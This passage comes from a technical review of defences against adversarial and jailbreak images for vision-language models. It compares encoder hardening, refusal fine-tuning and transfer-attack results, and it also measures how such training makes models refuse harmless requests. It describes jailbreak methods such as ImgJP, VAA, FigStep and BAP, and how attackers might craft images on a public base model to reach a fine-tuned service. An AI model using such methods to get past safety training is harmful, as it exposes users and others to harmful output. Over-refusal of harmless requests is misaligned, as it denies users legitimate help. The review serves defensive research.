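- training to withstand everyday damage such as noise and blur

They took one model from each group as a source. They then attacked the resulting model with perturbations from every public model, and if another member of a group produced a stronger attack than the chosen one, they used that one instead. For ImageNet and CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, they found no suitable public models in the third group, so they used three sources.

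All the training perturbations came from PGD. For the test, the researchers paired 24 public models, half of them hardened in some way, with 11 attack algorithms, making 264 combinations. The attacked score below is the accuracy under the most damaging combination. The middle row shows the best public adversarially trained model with the same architecture.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked |
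|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 0.0% | 81.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training | 85.3% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 32.8% | 63.0% | 36.2% |
| PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% | 76.2% | 50.8% | 78.6% | 63.0% |

On ImageNet, PubDef classifies as many images correctly under the worst of the 264 attacks as the adversarially trained model does with no attack. PubDef's lead under attack comes only partly from its better clean accuracy. The worst attack lowers PubDef's accuracy by 15.6 points and the adversarially trained model's by 26.8, so PubDef also resists these attacks better.

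PubDef also takes less compute to train. The researchers estimate that 50 epochs take about half as long as with adversarial training, and a developer who trains several models can reuse the perturbed images.

### One source or several

PubDef gives the most direct evidence that training against several source models helps, though only for CIFAR-10. Training against perturbations from four source models gave 88.6% accuracy under the worst attack. With a single source model, the best result was just over 55%, reached using either a model adversarially trained against L2-bounded perturbations or one trained on common image corruptions.

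Protection also spread unevenly. Training against the total-change source gave over 80% accuracy on images built on models hardened against per-pixel changes, but the reverse gave little protection. Leaving one group out of the four shows the same imbalance:

| Sources used in training | Clean | Worst transfer attack |
|---|---|---|
| All four groups | 96.1% | 88.6% |
| Without ordinary models | 95.4% | 83.4% |
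| Without per-pixel hardened models | 95.3% | 80.6% |
| Without total-change hardened models | 95.0% | 60.1% |
| Without everyday-damage models | 94.9% | 56.9% |

In every case, the worst attack came from the group left out. Once each group has a member, adding more sources makes little difference. Going from 4 sources to 8, 12 or 24 raised the score under attack by about one point and lowered the clean score by about one.

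The choice within each group matters. Sources drawn at random, one per group, averaged 77.3%. Sources drawn without the one-per-group rule averaged 62.9%, which is lower than ordinary adversarial training. A developer who picks a few convenient public models could therefore end up with less protection than ordinary adversarial training gives.

*MAPE* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with a defence that places a separate network in front of the classifier to remove perturbations, leaving the classifier's weights unchanged. The network works much less well when the attacker's proxy differs from the model that supplied its training images, so the method rotates among several source models and favours switches between dissimilar ones.

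### Unseen proxies, unseen attacks and white-box attacks

PubDef's training used only three or four of the 264 combinations. Its accuracy under the worst of all 264 was lower than its accuracy on the ones used in training, by 1.7 points on CIFAR-10, 1.8 on CIFAR-100 and 7.6 on ImageNet. An attack computed on four public models at once did no better than the best attack computed on one.

The "unseen" proxies were not fully held out. Sitawarin and colleagues looked at attacks from all the public models when deciding whether to swap a source, and made one swap for CIFAR-100 and one for ImageNet. They also tried several weightings of the sources and reported the best. The CIFAR-10 result is the clearest evidence that protection extends to new proxies, because it involved no swaps.

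They suspect that transferred perturbations occupy a small part of the space of possible perturbations, so a few examples cover it. This fits the results for proxies hardened against per-pixel changes. Among these, perturbations of the same picture had an average cosine similarity of 0.23, which is high for vectors with thousands of dimensions. The average was only 0.04 among ordinary proxies, so the explanation doesn't account for the good results against perturbations from ordinary proxies.

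An attacker with PubDef's weights can reduce its accuracy to 0% using PGD with enough steps. The researchers expected this, since PubDef is not trained on perturbations computed on the model itself. PubDef is also weak against an attacker who can query it repeatedly. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 queries per image lowered its accuracy to 8.8%, compared with 67.3% for the adversarially trained model. Adding random noise to every input raised PubDef's accuracy under this attack to 79.8%, but lowered its clean accuracy from 96.1% to 88.9%, which removed much of its advantage on clean images.

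### Which assumptions hold for VLMs

VLM developers know a good deal about which proxies attackers are likely to use. Many attacks start from a few public versions of CLIP, and an attacker with no special knowledge would probably start there too. PubDef's tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 included a zero-shot CLIP among their 24 proxies.

The assumption that attackers cannot train a model is much less safe. An attacker could harden a copy of public CLIP with fairly little compute and keep it private. The developer's defense would then depend on having a similar hardened model in the training list.

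That list should include hardened models. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025) ran nine attacks across 181 classifiers and found that hardened targets lose more accuracy, on average, to images from hardened proxies than to images from undefended ones. Testing with only undefended proxies understated the damage by a factor of up to 3.73. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) tested 36 classifiers and also found that images made with adversarially trained proxies transfer better.

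Fixed labels don't carry over directly. PubDef's loss needs one right answer per image, while a picture has many good captions. FARE suggests a way round this, because it uses the original encoder's vector for the clean image as the reference and needs no label. A developer could apply the same idea to images from a list of proxies:

$$L(\varphi,x) = \|\varphi(x)-\varphi_{\text{Org}}(x)\|_2^2 + \sum_S \pi_S\,\|\varphi(z_S)-\varphi_{\text{Org}}(x)\|_2^2$$

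Here *z<sub>S</sub>* is the image perturbed on proxy *S*, φ is the encoder being trained and φ<sub>Org</sub> is the original encoder. The first term is needed because a fixed list of perturbed images, unlike FARE's search, doesn't include the clean image.

The biggest difference between PubDef's setting and VLM fine-tuning is that a VLM and the attacker's proxy can share an encoder. PubDef trains its target from scratch, so no proxy is a copy of it. A VLM developer usually starts from public CLIP, and after brief fine-tuning the target is still very similar to the attacker's proxy. PubDef doesn't protect against attacks computed on its own weights, so it may also protect less against attacks from near-copies. The worst ImageNet attack on PubDef came from an ordinary ResNet-50, the same architecture as the target, and still left 63.0% accuracy. However, two separately trained ResNet-50s are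 much less alike than two fine-tuned copies of one CLIP encoder.

The secrecy requirement also rules out PubDef-style defenses for open VLMs. Publishing the encoder gives every attacker the white-box access that defeats it, while a FARE encoder keeps some protection against attackers with that access.

Perturbations from image-text models may also vary more from proxy to proxy than those from classifiers. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) argues that a perturbation transfers when its direction also raises the target's loss, and that attacks on these models tend to follow directions specific to the proxy. If so, a VLM developer might need more source models than the four PubDef uses.

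### An undefended CLIP as teacher

The closest work on CLIP itself uses a second model in a different role. In *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable*, Fu, Huang and Zhang (2026) found that perturbations computed on one version of CLIP often fail on a version with another architecture. In a test with perturbations of 4/255 and 8/255, the other versions kept at least 75% of their clean accuracy. They call this proxy robustness and use it to train a more robust CLIP.

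Their target is a CLIP encoder called ViT-B/32. A frozen, undefended CLIP with the related ViT-B/16 encoder acts as the teacher. At each step, PGD perturbs a picture to fool the target. The teacher classifies the same perturbed picture, usually correctly, and the developer adjusts the target to bring its class probabilities closer to the teacher's:

$$L = \text{KL}\big(p_{\text{target}}(x_{\text{adv}})\,\|\,p_{\text{teacher}}(x_{\text{adv}})\big)$$

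KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. PMG-AFT has a similar term, but it uses the target's original encoder as the guide, and at the start of training the same perturbation fools both. A teacher with a different architecture avoids this problem.

This loss reduces accuracy on clean images from other datasets when used alone, so Fu and colleagues split training into two stages. The first stage uses the teacher's predictions on clean images and a very low learning rate, and the developer keeps a running average of the weights. The second stage uses the loss above at a learning rate a thousand times higher. At the start of each epoch in this stage, the developer averages the current weights with those saved from the first stage.

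They trained on TinyImageNet and attacked the target directly at 1/255. The scores are averages over 16 datasets.

| Encoder | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 59.9% | 17.4% | 1.7% |
| TeCoA | 47.0% | 27.0% | – |
| PMG-AFT | 55.2% | 30.0% | 5.6% |
| Teacher's predictions, one stage | 52.3% | 38.1% | – |
| Full method | 57.8% | 35.2% | 11.4% |

The gain over PMG-AFT is less certain than it looks. PMG-AFT's developers reported 17.9% under AutoAttack at the same budget, well above both the 5.6% that Fu and colleagues measured for it and the new method's 11.4%. The undefended model scored 1.7% in both papers. Fu and colleagues retrained PMG-AFT with their own method's settings, which may not have suited it.

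"Transferable" in the paper's title describes how the target learns from the teacher. All the training perturbations come from the target itself, and the teacher provides better answers for the perturbed pictures. The perturbations seem to be essential. When the target learned to match the teacher's predictions on clean pictures only, it scored 11.7% under PGD, worse than with no defence.

The researchers also tried an attack that uses the gradients of both the target and the teacher, and the target scored 42.5%. They take this as evidence that the target is robust to an attacker who knows the method. But the target scores only 35.2% under an attack on it alone, so such an attacker would ignore the teacher.

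### Why a hardened teacher did worse

In ordinary image classification, researchers usually harden the teacher first, because students trained by an undefended teacher are also undefended. Fu and colleagues found that hardening a CLIP teacher made the student less accurate on datasets the teacher was not fine-tuned on. They adversarially fine-tuned the ViT-B/16 teacher on TinyImageNet and repeated the training without the two-stage procedure. The student's accuracy on attacked TinyImageNet images rose from 31.3% to 51.9%, but its average accuracy on nine other datasets fell from 43.2% to 25.6%.

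The student seems to have copied the teacher's specialisation. Its accuracy on clean images from those nine datasets averaged only 30.6%. The attack lowered this by just five points, so most of the loss in accuracy was already present on clean images. A plausible reason is that undefended CLIP's predictions still reflect its large and varied training set, while the fine-tuned teacher's predictions fit TinyImageNet's classes.

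This is evidence against a teacher hardened on one small dataset. It is weaker evidence against a teacher hardened with FARE, whose loss keeps vectors close to the original CLIP's. Fu and colleagues did not test a teacher of this kind.

### From ALIGN to CLIP

ALIGN, an image-text model from outside the CLIP family, was a worse teacher than ViT-B/16, although by Fu and colleagues' standard it should be an excellent one. It lost under two points of accuracy on average across seven datasets when they gave it images perturbed on CLIP. A CLIP trained with ALIGN as its teacher averaged 25% accuracy under attack and 49% on clean images, compared with about 31% and 61% on the same datasets with the ViT-B/16 teacher. PMG-AFT, which needs no second model, reached about 26% and 60%.

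A model that resists the target's perturbations is therefore not necessarily a good teacher. Fu and colleagues recommend choosing the teacher with the best clean accuracy on varied data. ALIGN's accuracy was only 31.9% on the clean TinyImageNet pictures used for training.

The researchers can't explain why proxy robustness occurs. Ordinary classifiers don't show it. Images perturbed using a small ResNet lowered the accuracy of six other classifiers from 84–93% to 6–15%. The researchers guess that training an image encoder together with a text encoder allows models to differ more.

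The effect may also depend on the attack being weak. Fu and colleagues used plain PGD, which fits the perturbation closely to one model. Huang and colleagues designed their universal patterns to transfer, and the patterns did much more damage to unseen CLIP encoders, though at the larger budget of 12/255. An undefended CLIP of another architecture is a useful source of labels during training, but its architecture is not a reliable defense.

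### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have trained a VLM on images perturbed using one proxy model and tested it on images perturbed using another. Wang and colleagues test DAFT similarly, exchanging perturbed images between LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, but they compute every training perturbation on the encoder they are training.

The experiment would be fairly simple. A developer could fine-tune three copies of CLIP's encoder with the label-free loss above: one on images perturbed using ordinary CLIP, one on images perturbed using TeCoA, and one on images perturbed using both plus an encoder from outside the CLIP family. The developer would then put each copy into LLaVA and test it on images perturbed using FARE, which was not used to train any of the copies. The comparison should also include LLaVA with a FARE encoder and LLaVA with an encoder fine-tuned for the same time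 on clean images.

Training on images perturbed using ordinary CLIP alone would probably add little, because FARE already blocks them almost completely. Hardened proxies are more promising, because images perturbed using TeCoA still do a lot of damage to LLaVA with FARE. If PubDef's results carry over, training on a single hardened proxy would protect well against perturbations from some proxies and poorly against those from others. The test would need at least one held-out proxy of each kind to show this.

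## Fine-tuning on refusal examples

The transfer tests so far measured wrong captions, answers and labels. Jailbreak images are instead meant to make the model comply with harmful requests. A hardened encoder can keep the image's embedding near its usual position, but it doesn't change how the language model handles the request, so the model may still comply. Refusal fine-tuning trains the language model to refuse these requests.

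### Jailbreak images against hardened encoders

Schlarmann and colleagues ran a small jailbreak test on LLaVA-1.5 with three encoders. For each encoder and perturbation budget, they computed a jailbreak image on LLaVA with that encoder, then showed it to the same model along with 40 harmful prompts. The table gives how many prompts produced harmful output.

| Encoder in LLaVA | Clean image | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 |
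|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 12 | 24 | 28 | 36 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 23 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 13 | 15 | 16 | 23 |

Hardening CLIP limits how many harmful answers the perturbation adds. At 64/255, the perturbation adds 24 with the original CLIP and 10 with FARE. At 32/255, eight times the budget used in training, it adds only three with FARE and none with TeCoA.

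FARE does not reduce the harmful answers that LLaVA gives without an attack. It trains the encoder to give a perturbed image the embedding of the clean one, so even perfect training would only return LLaVA to its behaviour on clean images, where it complies with about a third of the prompts.

The protection also varies by type of request. Between 32/255 and 64/255, FARE's total of harmful answers rises by seven. Prompts asking for attacks on identity groups account for six of these, going from 3 to 9 out of 11. On prompts about crime, FARE gives 2 harmful answers out of 13 at 64/255, compared with 9 for the undefended model. With so few prompts in each category, another image could easily give a different pattern.

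Schlarmann and colleagues call the test preliminary and warn that it might overestimate robustness, because they used a single attack and other researchers are still improving such attacks. The test is also purely white-box, so it does not measure any of the three encoders' robustness to transferred perturbations.

### VLGuard: refusals without perturbed images

The most direct way to reduce a model's compliance with harmful requests is to train it on examples of refusal. In 2024, Zong and colleagues released VLGuard, a dataset that pairs harmful pictures and questions with safe responses and also includes harmless examples. They fine-tuned LLaVA on it, without perturbing the pictures, and published the resulting models.

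Fine-tuning on refusal examples teaches the model to refuse harmful requests in ordinary form. The examples don't include the unusual inputs an attacker can produce by searching for pixel values that suppress the refusal. A model can therefore refuse reliably on every training image and still comply when it receives an image embedding unlike any it was trained on.

Yin, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks*, tested the LLaVA models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The ImgJP jailbreak attack succeeded on 75% of prompts with the undefended smaller model and 88% after VLGuard fine-tuning. On the larger model, VLGuard fine-tuning lowered the rate from 59% to 36%. The researchers computed each jailbreak image on the fine-tuned model under test, so these are white-box results.

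### SafeMLLM: training against a simulated attack

Yin and colleagues designed SafeMLLM to add the adversarial training that fine-tuning on refusal examples lacks, but their method does not perturb images.

Each round starts with four harmful requests. For each one, GPT-4 Turbo writes a refusal and the opening line of a compliant answer. The method then adds eight trainable vectors before the request and eight after it. The language model processes these vectors as if they were words. The vectors before the request stand in for a jailbreak image, because VLMs place the image's vectors before the text. Those after the request stand in for adversarial text added to the prompt.

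With the model's weights held fixed, the inner search adjusts the 16 vectors for 40 steps to make compliance more likely and refusal less likely. The method then holds the vectors fixed and updates the weights to bring the refusal back. For one request, the loss is

$$L_{\text{def}} = -\log p(r) - \lambda \log \sigma\big(\log p(r) - \log p(c)\big)$$

Here *p*(*r*) is the probability the model assigns to the refusal when the adversarial vectors surround the request, and *p*(*c*) is the probability of the compliant opening. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>) turns their difference into a number from 0 to 1, and λ is 0.1.

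The first term of the loss decreases as the refusal becomes more probable, and the second compares the probabilities of the two responses. Before weighting by λ, the second term is 0.69 when the responses are equally probable and 0.05 when the refusal is 20 times as probable as the other response.

Both terms matter. Yin and colleagues removed each term in turn from both the attack and the defence, then tested three 13-billion-parameter models against ImgJP. Without the comparison, ImgJP succeeded on 13.7% of prompts on average, versus 0% for the full method. With the comparison alone, it succeeded on 9.3%, and the models often produced strings of repeated words. The comparison only requires the refusal to be more probable than compliance, so training can satisfy it while making both very improbable.

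To preserve ordinary ability, each round also includes four harmless questions about pictures, and the method adds the usual training loss on their known answers. The updates change the connecting layer and the language model through LoRA, which trains small added matrices in place of the full weights. The image encoder stays unchanged. Training uses 100 harmful requests and 500 harmless examples, and runs for 250 rounds, which takes about four hours on one GPU.

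SafeMLLM defends against image attacks without using images. Its inner search uses eight vectors in place of a picture. Yin and colleagues compared it with a version that perturbs a real picture instead. On the smaller LLaVA, the ImgJP attack succeeded on 6% of prompts with SafeMLLM and 5% with the picture version. On the larger LLaVA, it succeeded on 0% with either. Perturbing pictures made each round four to seven times slower, because LLaVA represents a picture with 576 vectors.

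The vectors also don't depend on any particular image encoder or proxy. Every jailbreak image reaches the language model as a set of vectors, whichever model the attacker used to compute it, so a model that refuses harmful requests regardless of the vectors would also resist transferred images. SafeMLLM only approximates this, because its search covers eight vectors at a time and can miss harmful combinations.

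### Results on image attacks

The next table gives the percentage of harmful prompts on which each attack succeeded, averaged over the two sizes of LLaVA. ImgJP and VAA are jailbreak images that Yin and colleagues computed on each fine-tuned model, with no limit on how much any pixel could change. FigStep and MM-SafetyBench are fixed sets of images containing readable harmful words. R2D2 and CAT are adversarial training methods for language models, which the researchers applied to LLaVA's language model alone before reconnecting it to the encoder.

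| Defence | ImgJP | VAA | FigStep | MM-SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0 | 48.8 | 43.0 | 25.3 |
| VLGuard | 62.0 | 8.8 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| R2D2 | 44.0 | 17.5 | 41.0 | 21.3 |
| CAT | 6.5 | 2.5 | 17.0 | 8.3 |
| SafeMLLM | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

SafeMLLM also did well on four other models, two versions each of MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP. Across all six, ImgJP's average success rate fell from 64.0% to 1.5% and VAA's from 35.8% to 0.4%.

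Yin and colleagues conclude that VLGuard cannot defend against white-box attacks. That is fair for ImgJP but too strong for VAA, whose success rate VLGuard cut by more than four fifths without adversarial training.

CAT's results suggest that much of the protection comes from the language model. CAT uses no images, yet it lowers ImgJP's success rate on LLaVA from 67.0% to 6.5%. R2D2 lowers it only to 44.0%, perhaps because it trains against changes to the wording, while CAT, like SafeMLLM, trains against changes to the vectors. An image can produce vectors that no sequence of words can. But CAT is less reliable on other models. ImgJP still succeeded on half of the prompts with the larger MiniGPT-4.

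None of these tests used a proxy model. In the ImgJP and VAA tests, the attacker had the weights of the fine-tuned target, which is normally a harder test of the defence than a transfer attack. FigStep and MM-SafetyBench use the same images for every target, and those images were made without using any model's gradients.

A low white-box attack success rate can mislead if training has only made the attacker's search harder, as Tramèr and colleagues found with image classifiers. Yin and colleagues ran each attack with its original settings and did not adapt it to SafeMLLM. Testing the defended model on images computed on undefended LLaVA would be a useful check, because gradient masking in the defended model can't affect a search run on another model. If those images succeeded more often than the white-box images, the figures of 3.0% and 0.0% would be too low.

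SafeMLLM's training also does not stop small perturbations from distorting the encoder's image embeddings, so an adversarial image made using ordinary CLIP would probably still cause the model to write a wrong caption. A developer who wants protection against both wrong captions and jailbreaks might combine a FARE encoder with refusal fine-tuning of the language model, but none of these studies tested the combination.

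### E2AT: perturbing the picture and the prompt together

E2AT, a 2025 method originally called ProEAT, trains on perturbed images. It updates the language model and the layer connecting it to the image encoder, but leaves the encoder fixed.

One part of the training resembles FARE, but it compares the connecting layer's outputs for the perturbed and clean pictures instead of the encoder's. If *F* is the encoder followed by the connecting layer, the loss is

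$$L_{\text{projector}} = \|F(x_{\text{adv}}) - F(x)\|_2^2$$

The other part trains the model to refuse. The developers paired 520 harmful questions with ImageNet pictures perturbed by up to 8/255 and added adversarial text to the questions. The loss falls as the model assigns a higher probability to a refusal. A second loss, on ordinary questions and clean pictures, preserves the model's usual answers.

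During training, E2AT gives more weight to whichever of these two losses has recently been higher. It keeps a running average of each loss and sets the loss's weight to that average's share of the sum of the two averages. For example, if the ordinary loss has recently averaged 1 and the refusal loss 3, their weights are 0.25 and 0.75.

The developers also add a term that they say keeps the model's behaviour consistent. As written, the term subtracts a reference model's losses from the current model's, for both losses. If the reference model's weights are fixed, its losses are constants, and subtracting them doesn't change the gradient. The term would then only scale up the two losses that training already uses.

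They tested E2AT on JailBreakV-28K, a set of 28,000 jailbreak attempts. Three of its five attack types use text that other researchers wrote to jailbreak language models. These are labelled "transfer attacks" in the benchmark, but they don't involve transferred image perturbations. The other two types are FigStep and pictures related to the harmful request. The table gives attack success rates on LLaVA in per cent, with the average over all five types in the last column.

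| Defence | Text templates | FigStep | Related pictures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69 | 36 | 32 | 45.2 |
| Hardened encoder | 64 | 34 | 25 | 43.8 |
| VLGuard | 50 | 0 | 0 | 11.2 |
| E2AT | 8 | 18 | 0 | 5.4 |

Hardening the encoder barely helps here, as expected for attacks that rely on wording or readable content. E2AT has the lowest average because it resists text templates much better than VLGuard. On the two image attacks, VLGuard does as well as E2AT or better, even though its training used no perturbed images.

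These figures are not very precise. The developers report 57.7% accuracy for LLaVA with E2AT in several comparisons, apparently for the same model, but the FigStep rate reported with it varies between 18%, 7% and 4%.

Neither image attack in the table is a perturbation. BAP, which alters both the image and the wording, is the closest test of what E2AT trains against. It succeeded in 68 of 100 attempts on undefended LLaVA and 2 of 100 on LLaVA with E2AT. The developers assume the attacker knows the defence, which implies that the images were made using the trained target rather than a proxy.

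### Refusing harmless requests

A model that refused every request would score 0% on all these jailbreak tests. Over-refusal, or refusing harmless requests, is the trade-off here, as the loss of clean performance is in encoder hardening.

Yin and colleagues showed how easily this happens by leaving the harmless examples out of SafeMLLM's training. GPT-4 Turbo then rated from 1 to 10 the models' answers to 100 ordinary questions about pictures. All the models below have 13 billion parameters.

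| Training | MiniGPT-4 | InstructBLIP | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeMLLM without harmless examples | 2.10 | 1.97 | 7.29 |
| Full SafeMLLM | 6.81 | 7.34 | 7.45 |

Yin and colleagues attribute the low scores to many refusals. LLaVA hardly changes, possibly because its language model, Vicuna 1.5, already had some safety training and needed smaller updates. The researchers offer that explanation for a different finding, that removing parts of SafeMLLM hardly affected LLaVA's resistance to ImgJP.

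With the harmless examples included, ordinary answers reportedly remain about as good as before. However, the 100 test questions come from the same dataset as the 500 harmless training examples, though the two sets don't overlap. Most users who run into over-refusal ask something that sounds dangerous but isn't, such as which household cleaners are unsafe to mix. The test questions are ordinary ones about photographs, so they give little idea of how the model handles such requests.

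The wording of the refusals also affects how well the model answers ordinary questions. E2AT compares two versions of LLaVA, one trained to give the same apology every time and one trained to give varied refusals written by GPT-4. On LLaVA-Bench, a small set of ordinary questions about pictures, undefended LLaVA scored 54.5%, the version with the fixed apology 50.5%, and the version with varied refusals 57.7%. E2AT reports that the version with the fixed apology also apologised in reply to legitimate questions, because a single sentence is easy to learn and therefore easy to overuse.

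The fixed apology did protect better against FigStep, which succeeded 0% of the time, compared with 18% with the varied refusals. The rise from 54.5% to 57.7% probably comes more from the ordinary instruction data in E2AT's training than from the refusals.

E2AT's headline figures for another model, Bunny, combine results from different stages of training. The developers report 54.7% accuracy on ordinary questions, just below the undefended model's 55.4%, and an average jailbreak rate of 0.2%. In their breakdown by epoch, the 54.7% accuracy comes from the first epoch, when FigStep still succeeded 17% of the time. The jailbreak rates match those of the second and third epochs, when accuracy was 52.7% and 51.3%. The stronger protection therefore lowers accuracy by about three to four points.

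VLGuard's over-refusal is harder to judge because neither Yin and colleagues nor E2AT's developers report how often it refuses harmless requests. E2AT's developers claim that VLGuard damages the model's ability to connect pictures with language, but their table of accuracy on ordinary questions omits VLGuard. VLGuard's near-zero rates on FigStep and MM-SafetyBench would look less impressive if the model also refused harmless questions about pictures that contain text.

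### Jailbreak images rarely transfer

These tests used only image perturbations generated on the target model itself. Jailbreak images are difficult to transfer from a proxy, even to a target with no defence.

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues studied more than 40 open VLMs with different encoders, language models and training data. They computed jailbreak images on 30 of the models, one at a time, and had Claude 3 Opus score how harmful and useful the resulting answers were. Every image worked on the model it was computed on, across many different harmful requests, but none worked to a meaningful degree on any other model.

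Sharing an encoder or a language model made no difference. In contrast, when Schlarmann and colleagues moved misdescription images between LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, the shared CLIP encoder was enough for the images to ruin the captions.

Adding more proxies didn't improve transfer either. Schaeffer and colleagues computed images on three groups of eight VLMs each. Every image jailbroke all eight models in its group but none outside it. By contrast, Huang and colleagues had found that adding proxies steadily increased transfer for images meant to make a model misdescribe them.

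They then looked for easier cases, using pairs of VLMs that started from identical weights and differed in one aspect of training:

- **Additional training data.** An image computed on one model raised the harmfulness score of three close relatives from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. It reached about 87.5% on the model it came from.
- **Further training on the same data.** The image partly transferred to later versions of the same model, but its effect faded with each additional epoch.
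- **A different training procedure.** One model's developers trained the connecting layer and language model together from the start, and the other's trained the connecting layer alone first. The image did not transfer at all.

The third result is surprising because both models had the same encoder and the same initial language model. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* takes this as strong evidence that transfer depends on how the encoder's output enters the language model. It alternatively suggests that an image has so many adjustable values that the search can settle on a solution that fits only one model.

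When the attacker had several models closely related to the target, computing an image on more of them together improved transfer considerably. Schaeffer and colleagues report that serious efforts mostly failed to produce transferable jailbreaks, but stress that they are not claiming none exist. Later researchers found that jailbreak images computed on a public base model can transfer to models fine-tuned from it.

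In the same study, a white-box attack needed about the same number of steps whether or not the VLM's language model had undergone safety training. Ordinary refusal training apparently gives little protection against an attacker who has the model's weights, which is consistent with VLGuard's poor results on ImgJP.

### Crediting a defence with low transfer

If jailbreak images from an unrelated proxy fail on the undefended model, their failure on the refusal-tuned one is not evidence that fine-tuning protects against them. Suppose an undefended VLM complies with 15% of harmful requests on both clean and transferred images, while the fine-tuned version complies with 1% on both. Fine-tuning has made the model much safer, but not by countering the perturbation, which did not raise compliance in the undefended model.

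A meaningful test needs a proxy whose jailbreak images also work on the undefended target. The obvious choice is the public model that the developer fine-tuned. An attacker who suspects that a service runs a fine-tuned LLaVA can download ordinary LLaVA and compute a jailbreak image on it. The target then differs from the proxy only in its refusal training, so the pair is much like the closely related models between which Schaeffer and colleagues found partial transfer.

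No one appears to have published this test for SafeMLLM, E2AT or VLGuard. SafeMLLM might do very well, since its white-box attack success rates are already low. The test would be more informative for VLGuard, because a defence that fails when the attacker has its weights could still be adequate against images optimised on the base model.

The test would also need a control, such as a copy of LLaVA fine-tuned for the same time on harmless examples only. In the experiments by Schaeffer and colleagues, a few more epochs of ordinary training made a model less vulnerable to images computed on its earlier version. Refusal fine-tuning also changes the weights, and some of the drop in transfer could come from that change alone. Comparing the refusal-tuned model with the control would show how much of the protection comes from the refusals.

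## The cost on unperturbed images

A hardened encoder processes every image a VLM receives, and in most services hardly any of those images are perturbed. If hardening makes captions of ordinary images worse, it does so for all users. Similarly, refusal fine-tuning makes models refuse some harmless requests.

### What LLaVA loses

Schlarmann and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 on clean images with the original CLIP encoder and four hardened ones. The COCO and Flickr30k columns show caption scores. The VQAv2 and TextVQA columns show question-answering accuracy, and TextVQA questions require reading words in the picture. The classification column shows the encoder's own average accuracy on 13 datasets other than ImageNet.

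| Encoder | COCO | Flickr30k | VQAv2 | TextVQA | Classification | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 77.5 | 74.5 | 37.1 | 73.1 | 84.5 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 109.9 | 71.1 | 71.7 | 31.9 | 67.0 | 80.8 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 102.4 | 61.6 | 68.3 | 27.6 | 61.1 | 76.3 |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 98.4 | 57.1 | 66.9 | 24.1 | 60.0 | 75.9 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 88.3 | 48.6 | 63.2 | 20.7 | 54.2 | 72.2 |

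FARE trained at 4/255 scores higher than TeCoA trained at 2/255 in every column, so the choice of loss matters more here than halving the perturbation budget used in training.

POPE tests for object hallucination, in which a model reports things that are not in the picture, by asking yes-or-no questions such as whether the image contains a knife. Its F1 score combines how often a "yes" is right with how many of the objects present the model finds. Schlarmann and colleagues conclude that TeCoA makes LLaVA hallucinate much more. But F1 also falls when a model misses objects, and some of the drop must come from that. In one of their examples, LLaVA with TeCoA answers "no" when asked about people who are clearly visible.

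A bigger language model doesn't make up for the loss, presumably because the missing detail never reaches it. With the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA, switching to the FARE encoder trained at 4/255 lowers the COCO score from 119.1 to 101.4, slightly below the 7-billion-parameter model's score with the same encoder.

The same FARE training lowers accuracy on a set of illustrated science questions only slightly, from 64.5% to 62.3%. Schlarmann and colleagues take this as evidence that FARE leaves reasoning intact. But each question comes with a written explanation of the relevant concept, so a model may often be able to answer with little information from the picture.

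### Why reading and fine distinctions suffer most

With FARE trained at 4/255, LLaVA loses 8% of its score on VQAv2, 11% on COCO and 26% on TextVQA. With TeCoA at the same budget, it loses 44% on TextVQA. The losses vary just as much across the classification datasets. The table gives accuracy on clean images, in per cent.

| Dataset | Original CLIP | FARE, 2/255 | FARE, 4/255 | TeCoA, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
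| Everyday objects (Caltech101) | 83.3 | 84.8 | 84.7 | 78.4 |
| Pet breeds | 93.2 | 91.1 | 87.1 | 76.1 |
| Car models | 77.9 | 70.5 | 63.8 | 37.9 |
| Flower species | 79.2 | 70.6 | 58.1 | 38.4 |
| Aircraft models | 31.8 | 26.7 | 22.0 | 11.8 |
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 62.6 | 25.4 | 18.3 | 22.5 |

Schlarmann and colleagues don't test why some tasks suffer more than others, so this explanation is an inference. Adversarial training teaches an encoder to respond less to small changes in pixel values. Telling two aircraft models apart, or an 8 from a 3 on a distant sign, depends on detail that takes up few pixels, and an encoder that relies on broad shapes will lose some of that detail. The perturbations can't be erasing the letters, since printed text usually differs from its background by far more than the 4/255 budget.

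The training images probably matter too. FARE preserves the encoder's original vectors only on ImageNet photographs, and ImageNet has few satellite images or close-ups of text. But it has over a hundred breeds of dog, which may be why accuracy holds up much better on pet breeds than on car models, although both tasks require fine distinctions. When FARE is trained at 2/255, EuroSAT accounts for nearly half of the total accuracy loss across the 13 datasets. The average loss on the other twelve is about 3.3 points.

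The damage comes from making the encoder robust on one kind of image without protecting its behaviour on other kinds. Unfamiliar images can't be the whole explanation, because if FARE trained with a perturbation budget of zero, its loss would start at zero and the encoder would never change.

### How many images must be attacked before hardening pays

Suppose a share *p* of incoming images carries a transferred perturbation. With *C* for clean scores, *T* for transferred scores, *u* for undefended and *h* for hardened, a model's average score is (1 − *p*)*C* + *pT*. The hardened model has the higher average once *p* exceeds

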